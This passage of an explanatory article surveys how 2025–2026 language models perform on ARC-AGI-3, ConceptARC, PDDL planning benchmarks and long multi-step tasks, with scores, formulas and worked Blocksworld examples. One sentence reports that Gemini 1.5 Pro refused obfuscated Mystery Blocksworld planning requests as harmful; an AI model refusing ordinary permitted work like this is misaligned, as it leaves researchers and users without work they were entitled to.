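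The designers had ten members of the public try each game, and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. The tests involved 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The designers also sent games that people found too hard back for revision, so the human result follows partly from how they chose the games.

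### Scoring by the number of actions

In line with Chollet's definition, the score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, *h*. If the model needs *a* actions, its score for the level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%, on that level. A model that needs 20 actions gets 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error, and the limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky trick from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

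Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline player but doesn't complete the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline player on each of those three levels, it scores 10%.

To save money, official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model that needed 100 actions would have to stop at 50 and score 0% instead of 1%, a difference the foundation considers negligible.

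A model can therefore make some progress and still score very low. If every game had five levels, a model that completed only the first level of each, using 2.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, would score about 1%. That baseline is also harder to match than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. It used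 fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

In newer results that Faisal reported in December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%. The table shows percentage scores on private games.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
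| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

Smaller systems improved as well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built agents on an open-weight Qwen model that ran offline on limited hardware. The agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Without training on the test games, they scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will require new ideas rather than the discovery of a hidden rule.

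### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that gives a model observations, tools and memory during a test. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends it again, and a single frame of 4,096 cells takes up a lot of text. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, in a form only the provider can read, and condenses it when it grows too long.

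OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose when its reasoning was retained and condensed. Its low scores had puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these changes.

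GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show the same dependence on memory. With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upward and cost less to run. More reasoning apparently made up for some of the lost memory, but made little difference once the memory was restored.

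The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because all models work under the same conditions. The adapter score seems more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games. But keeping good notes is also a useful skill, and models that lose 30 points or more without their earlier reasoning are evidently not very good at it.

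Other harnesses do contain hints, or at least a strategy that people designed for the test. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The model could evidently read the frames and send valid moves, but it lacked a way to approach the game, which the harness provided in only one case.

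Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% with the official setup. The researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result, so the comparison somewhat favors their method. The foundation keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because these games are easier and it can't rule out that people used them to design a system.

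The harness can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% over the year, since both scores used the standard harness. Practice on similar games might explain part of it, because developers have had the public games since March and could generate similar ones, as they could with the grids. The private games were chosen to limit how much such practice could help. The results are still strong evidence that late-2026 models can discover the rules and goal of a small game by exploring it, but weaker evidence that they can do the same in situations very unlike such a game.

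### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Scores on the original ARC also don't show which rules the models found. In the small task above, the rule "remove the color with the higher number" fits both examples, because 4 is greater than 2 and 7 is greater than 3. It also gives the right output for the test grid, where 6 is greater than 1. But the numbers are arbitrary labels. If the two colors in the test grid were swapped, the rule would wrongly remove the lower shape.

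ConceptARC, a set of easier tasks that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, is useful for checking whether a solver found the intended rule, because each task has one main idea. It covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. Beger and colleagues gave all 480 test grids to three reasoning models from 2025 and asked for the rule in words along with the output. Members of the team then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with them. They also judged rules that people had written in the 2023 study. Four of them independently judged a sample of the rules, and pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time.

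For the results below, the models received grids as digits, used medium reasoning effort and were allowed to run Python code. The last four columns break down the correct outputs.

| | Correct outputs | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
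| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct outputs from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people the figure was 7%, or 9% excluding the rules that nobody could classify. Those unclear rules make the comparison less certain, because if all of them were unintended, people would have done about as badly as o3. That is unlikely, since many were probably careless descriptions. But people also saw pictures, in which colors have no numbers, so they could not have taken the shortcut with the digits, and nobody has tested people on the digit version.

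The output matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases that the team checked, but this doesn't establish that the stated rule reflects the model's real process. The kind of rule also often changed between attempts at the same grid. When each model solved 48 of the test grids three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the grids.

### When the grids are pictures

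The models did far worse with images than with digits. Without tools, o3's score fell from 77.1% with digits to 5.6% with images, Claude's from 60.2% to 5.2% and Gemini's from 66.0% to 4.2%. Python helped o3 most, raising its score with images to 29.2%, because the model could use image-processing software to find the cells. With digits, Python made little difference to o3, but going from low to medium reasoning effort raised its score from 68.3% to 77.1%.

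Many of the failures with images happened because the models misread the grid. They often misjudged its size or put an object slightly out of place. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the right output for only 29.2%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. Output accuracy alone therefore overstated how often the models found the intended rule when the grids were given as digits and understated it when they were given as images.

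### Does an unintended rule count as a failure?

A few examples never determine a single rule, and the ARC instructions don't forbid using the digits, so a model that finds a pattern other than the intended one has still solved the problem as posed. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call such rules incorrect, but they object to inferring from correct outputs that a model has grasped the ideas the tasks were built on.

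The unintended rules differ widely in how well they would work on new grids. In a task about shapes stacked on top of one another, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose cells filled the space around it most sparsely, which works only when the bottom shape happens to be the sparsest. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini removed magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. That is a reasonable way to define "outside", and it would work for containers of many shapes. The team counted both rules as unintended, but only Claude's is clearly a shortcut. The share of unintended rules therefore probably overstates how often the models relied on patterns that would soon fail on new grids.

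The intended rule is still preferable for a practical reason, which is that someone who works with a model has to predict what it will do next, and this is easier if its rule is about objects rather than code numbers. The models' rules tended to be about cells, rows and values, while people's rules were more often about shapes and objects.

### Ten test grids instead of three

Testing the same rule on more grids can expose a shortcut without anyone having to judge its wording. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolor everything inside the rectangle". They produced 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with three examples and ten test grids per task. They reviewed all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

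The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. So in about 70% of the tasks it solved some grids but not others, although the rule was the same. If its successes had been spread at random across tasks, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of them (0.635 to the tenth power), so it did have a reliable method for some tasks. For the others, it may have found a partial rule or made mistakes writing out the grid, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main cause, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.9% of the tasks.

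The models did best on tasks where position decides the answer, such as finding a center (83.3% for Qwen3.5-27B), and worst at counting (33.3%) and at telling same from different (36.3%). Signals inside the models also grouped the tasks more by the action required, such as recoloring or moving, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". This fits the finding that models often describe a task in different terms than its designers do. However, the evidence is correlational, and Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the models use these groupings to solve the tasks.

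They also trained a very small model (18 million parameters) directly on the examples from the new tasks. With three examples per task, it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77.4%, and all ten grids in 58.3% of the tasks, which is better than any of the large models did from three examples. Ranking by score alone would put this small model first, even though it needed eight times as many examples and a thousand rounds of training on them. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency to avoid ranking systems this way.

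## Formal planning tasks: plans that a program can check

A formal planning task states every rule in advance, so a program can check any plan a model writes, however unusual. When a puzzle hides its rule, people can disagree about whether a model found the right one. Formal planning tasks come from automated planning, a branch of computer science with its own solvers and competitions, so researchers can also compare a language model with software designed for planning.

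### A three-block task in PDDL

Researchers write these tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions that change them. A task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. Here is the definition of stacking, followed by a task with three blocks:

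```
(:action stack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
                     (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:objects a b c)
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks. To stack one on the other, the hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The action then makes three facts true and two facts false. At the start of this task, c is on a. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c, which takes six actions.

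| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| unstack c from a | c is on a and clear, hand is empty | hand holds c, a is clear |
| put down c | hand holds c | c is on the table and clear |
| pick up b | b is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds b |
| stack b on c | hand holds b, c is clear | b is on c and clear |
| pick up a | a is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds a |
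| stack a on b | hand holds a, b is clear | a is on b: goal reached |

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step. It starts from the initial facts, checks the preconditions of the first action, updates the facts and moves on to the next action. It accepts the plan only if every action was possible and the goal is true at the end. The usual validator for PDDL is VAL.

Another plan might be to take c off a, put a on b, and then put b on c. It sounds reasonable because it deals with the two halves of the goal in the order given. A validator would reject it at the fifth action, picking up b, because a is on top of b.

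### The same task without meaningful names

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a task with random strings and leaves everything else alone:

```
(:action k7w
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (v3q ?x) (m9d ?y))
  :effect       (and (r2j ?x ?y) (m9d ?x) (t6n)
                     (not (v3q ?x)) (not (m9d ?y))))

(:objects o41 o87 o15)
(:init (z5h o41) (z5h o87) (r2j o15 o41)
       (m9d o87) (m9d o15) (t6n))
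(:goal (and (r2j o41 o87) (r2j o87 o15)))
```

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. It uses names only to check whether they match, so "clear" and "m9d" are equally good labels, and the renamed problem is no harder for it than the original. A language model loses the hint that stacking puts one thing on top of another, and whatever it learned from the many Blocksworld examples in its training text. People would probably slow down too, so a drop in score shows that a model was relying on the names but doesn't show that it can't plan.

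### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Early claims that language models could plan mostly rested on everyday tasks, for which a model may have already read a suitable plan. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) instead used Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics. Its software translated PDDL tasks into English, turned the model's answer back into PDDL and checked it with a validator. Besides writing plans, models had to complete other tasks, such as predicting the result of a plan or replanning after an unexpected change. In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan was valid, but it first moved the red block unnecessarily and used six actions where four would have been enough.

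PlanBench also has obfuscated versions, the best known of which is Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names with misleading words. This removes a hint, but it also led Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse the requests as harmful.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for 600 tasks with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. On Mystery Blocksworld, no ordinary language model reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% when the prompt explained which word stood for which, although language models are good at translating between two vocabularies.

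The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery tasks. With random strings it solved 37.3%, though Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format for that test. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every task in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. On average, o1-preview took between 40 seconds and almost two minutes, and 100 tasks cost about $42.

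Later models without a trained chain of thought still did much worse on obfuscated tasks than on ordinary ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 92% of a set of Blocksworld puzzles but 18% of the Mystery versions. QwQ-32B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model, did well on both, although it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before solving a Mystery puzzle.

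The 2026 version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent scores. Without any tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks and did about as well on three other PlanBench sets, so the benchmark has little left to measure for models at that level. GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Its settings may be the cause, because it averaged 28% over the four sets while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. The grading was also less reliable than a validator would have been. GPT-5 mini graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, and its score for the same GPT-5.4 results on Mystery Blocksworld varied by six points across three gradings.

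### Language models against competition planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks that were much harder than a five-block task, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. The other domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running an elevator (Miconic), coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport).

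Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planners were LAMA, which is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which were winners in the 2023 competition. They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long. The table shows how many tasks each solved, with results for the obfuscated version after the slash. Scorpion Maidu has a single score because obfuscation doesn't affect it.

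| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 | 38 / 34 |
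| Transport | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 | 16 / 9 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245 / 231** | **205 / 152** | **157 / 93** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, including DecStar (227) and LAMA (204). But its lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. It did far better than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. In the other six domains together, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253. It's probably safest to call the result a draw, which is still remarkable given that GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Some of the plans were also very long, including a valid one with 1,729 steps that GPT-5 wrote for an elevator task.

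Obfuscation affected the models very differently. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved and GPT-5 lost 26%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. GPT-4.1 solved no obfuscated tasks. All of these models are older than the ones that later solved ARC-AGI-3.

Gemini's reasoning shows that random strings don't always hide what a task is. The model consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example because a task involved pushing things around a grid, and could then use anything it had learned about them in training. It never identified the other four domains, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that it lost very few tasks there. In the table, Gemini went from 104 to 97 solved tasks in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition gave it no visible advantage.

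Gemini did use many more reasoning tokens when the names in a task were obfuscated, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Even on ordinary tasks, language models need far more computation than planners do. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026) tried to separate structural difficulty, which they define as the length of the shortest plan, from the difficulty of reading unfamiliar names. In 40 Blocksworld tasks, they replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens, which does not change the length of the shortest plan.

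| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model never refused a task, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. Because the tasks were otherwise identical, the names must have caused the overall decline, though 40 tasks are too few to show much about the individual steps. The test used only Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model with no trained chain of thought, so the result explains the old Mystery Blocksworld scores better than it predicts how current models will perform.

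### Valid plans and shortest plans

A plan is optimal if no cheaper plan reaches the goal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks in which the blocks for the goal tower lie underneath other blocks. They chose tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. If *n* blocks belong in the goal tower and *d* is the number of blocks on top of each one at the start, the length is

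2 × (sum of all *d*) + 2 × (*n* − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two actions to stack. If the goal is to put one block on another, and one has seven blocks on top of it and the other has three, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

According to the abstract, language models track the optimal length "with near-perfect precision", but the detailed results are more modest. The table shows the number of valid plans, with the number of optimal ones in brackets.

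| What makes the tasks harder | Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More towers, taller towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 (16) | 7 (6) |
| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 (9) | 5 (2) |
| Taller towers, with a single goal block | 48 | 13 (13) | 2 (2) |
| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 (5) | 10 (5) |

Gemini found a valid plan for only about a third of the tasks. Its valid plans were usually optimal, except in the last set. Many of its invalid plans had the optimal number of steps, so the overall approach may have been right, with a mistake somewhere among hundreds of actions.

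Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per task, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. LAMA doesn't guarantee short plans, and a planner that does solved almost none of the tasks in 60 seconds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what planners can do with more time.

The first three sets also require very little search. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can clear each goal block in turn and then build the tower, and the formula counts those steps. The last set breaks the pattern because two goal blocks share a tower, so clearing the towers one by one wastes moves. Gemini's valid plans for these tasks were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. With eight towers, it needed 110 steps where LAMA found the optimal 84. Gemini had evidently learned an efficient routine for one kind of task and had trouble adapting it. Corrêa and colleagues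 consider classical planners still decisively ahead in optimal planning generally.

The researchers also rewrote the tasks as abstract graphs, in which the model detaches and attaches nodes instead of moving blocks. Gemini found the optimal plan for 14 tasks instead of 16 in the first set, five instead of nine in the second, and 14 instead of 13 in the third. These results fit its small losses under obfuscation.

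### Training in some domains and testing in others

None of these results show whether a model that learns to plan in one domain can plan in another, because the large models' training data is unknown. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) controlled part of the training by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on up to 4,000 solved tasks from each of ten competition domains. The model then solved 82.9% of new tasks from those domains but none of the 500 tasks from two domains left out of the fine-tuning data.

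The failed plans mostly followed PDDL syntax and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned to produce legal actions, but in a new domain it failed to choose useful ones.

Three changes to the training show what the model had picked up:

- **Meaningless names.** The average fell to 71.4%. In a domain called Maintenance it fell from 98% to 0%, while in Blocksworld it rose from 90% to 100%. Every task had its own set of names, so the model lost both their meaning and the chance to see the same name again in the next task.
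- **A shorter way of writing plans.** Leaving out timestamps and brackets lowered the average to 72.2% and the Blocksworld score to 4%, although the actions were the same.
- **Rewards from the validator.** Reinforcement learning that rewarded plans VAL accepted brought the average to 78.1%, and the Blocksworld score recovered to 92% despite the shorter format.

The model scored 0% on the unfamiliar domains every time. Belcamino and colleagues rightly limit this finding to their setup, since one very small model and ten domains can't settle whether training on planning transfers. One of the unfamiliar domains was about planetary rovers. After seeing examples only from other domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 rover tasks and GPT-5 solved 14, though both may have seen the rover domain in training, since it is publicly available.

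Transfer seems to be easier when the model doesn't have to write the plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose how to repair a faulty PDDL description before a classical planner solves the task. On four domains left out of training, its success rate was within about five to eight points of its rate on familiar domains. The largest drops came on obfuscated domains. The planner already works in any domain, so the model only had to transfer its skill at spotting what was wrong with a description.

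### One planning ability or two?

Planning involves several kinds of questions, and a model may be good at only some of them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions of eight types. Some are about which actions are possible now or what a given action would change. Others are about which situations can ever arise, or about landmarks, facts that every successful plan has to make true at some point. In the three-block task, "the hand holds c" is a landmark, because the hand has to move c out of the way before it can use a.

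The researchers fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer is the product of two chances, one for each ability:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is how strong the language model is in an ability, *b* is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly only 18% of the time. This version fitted the answers better than both a version with a single planning ability and one in which the two abilities could compensate for each other.

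The first ability, reasoning about single actions and their effects, improved as models grew larger and wrote out their reasoning. The second, reasoning about what can be reached from a given state, hardly changed. When asked which actions could ever become possible, models answered 2.8% of open-ended questions correctly. They answered 63.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

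Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable states, and its accuracy on one type of reachability question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly.

The second ability may be more about making exhaustive lists than about reachability. Questions that ask which actions are possible right now belong to the first group, but they also relied heavily on the second ability, and models did far better on them too when they could choose from given answers. This would help explain how models that are poor at such questions could still write good plans, because a plan needs only one route to the goal. It's unclear whether the strongest models share the weakness, since no model in the study had more than 27 billion parameters.

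### What is left of the claim that language models can't plan

The claim is no longer true in general. The best reasoning models write valid plans with hundreds of steps for newly generated tasks, and at least one does almost as well when the names are random. Kambhampati explained the early scores as approximate retrieval, but that can't explain these results unless the term is stretched to include working through a new problem step by step. The claim still holds reasonably well for the models it was originally about, which answer without a trained chain of thought. By 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues were treating o1 as a different kind of system.

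Part of the original argument was that planning requires search and backtracking, which a program that writes one token after another can't do systematically. Good scores don't fully answer this, because many tasks can be solved without much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from there, which always works but can waste moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) looked for search in the written reasoning of models playing four-in-a-row. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people did. Stronger human players mainly search deeper, but search depth did not explain how well the models played once the researchers controlled for how many alternatives the models considered. But written reasoning may not record everything a model computes, and other researchers have found signs of planning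 in models' internal activations.

Language models also can't guarantee their results. A classical planner's plans are correct by construction, and some planners can prove that a task has no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld tasks, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. Newer models may do better, but a user still needs an outside check to know whether a particular plan works.

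A language model and a planner can be combined, with the model translating a request into PDDL and the planner solving it. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, this raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33.3% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve, stayed at about 97%. But the planner and the validator work only from what is in the PDDL. If the model omits the fact that the furniture shop closes at noon, a plan to arrive at one o'clock will pass every check.

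## Long tasks and tasks whose constraints appear midway

A model can get nearly every step of a long task right and still fail, because one mistake may spoil everything that follows. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
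| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A difference that hardly shows in a short test can therefore decide whether a long task succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model finishes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If steps succeed independently, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long. Benchmarks of short questions can therefore make progress look slow while the length of task a model can handle is growing quickly.

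### When steps are not independent

Real models violate both assumptions. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of them, its effective per-step accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it finishes 99% of tasks, however long they are. Clustering can also hurt performance if one mistake makes the next more likely.

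Sinha and colleagues found the harmful kind in a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If *river* is 41 and *chair* is −17, the total after both is 24. The task requires no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. But without a chain of thought, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time.

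To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models did better in long conversations but were no better at handling the inserted errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh.

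The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Models that answered without chain of thought managed no more than six.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits real results poorly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes many similar tokens, and that it picks a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* that roughly counts the wrong tokens competing with the right one. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

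accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*r*·*c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* set to 0.0001 for illustration, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. By this account, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, which can look like a sudden breakdown although only the length has changed. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one.

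### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Raju and Netrapalli were responding to a claim that Apple researchers had made in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
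- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a trained chain of thought.

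On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively.

Two further results seemed harder to explain. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size where they began to fail, even though they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. They also failed at about the same size whether or not the prompt contained a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

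Part of the collapse occurs because each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which implies an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The models must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, which would happen if noise accumulated or if a model stopped working carefully.

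### Objections and replies

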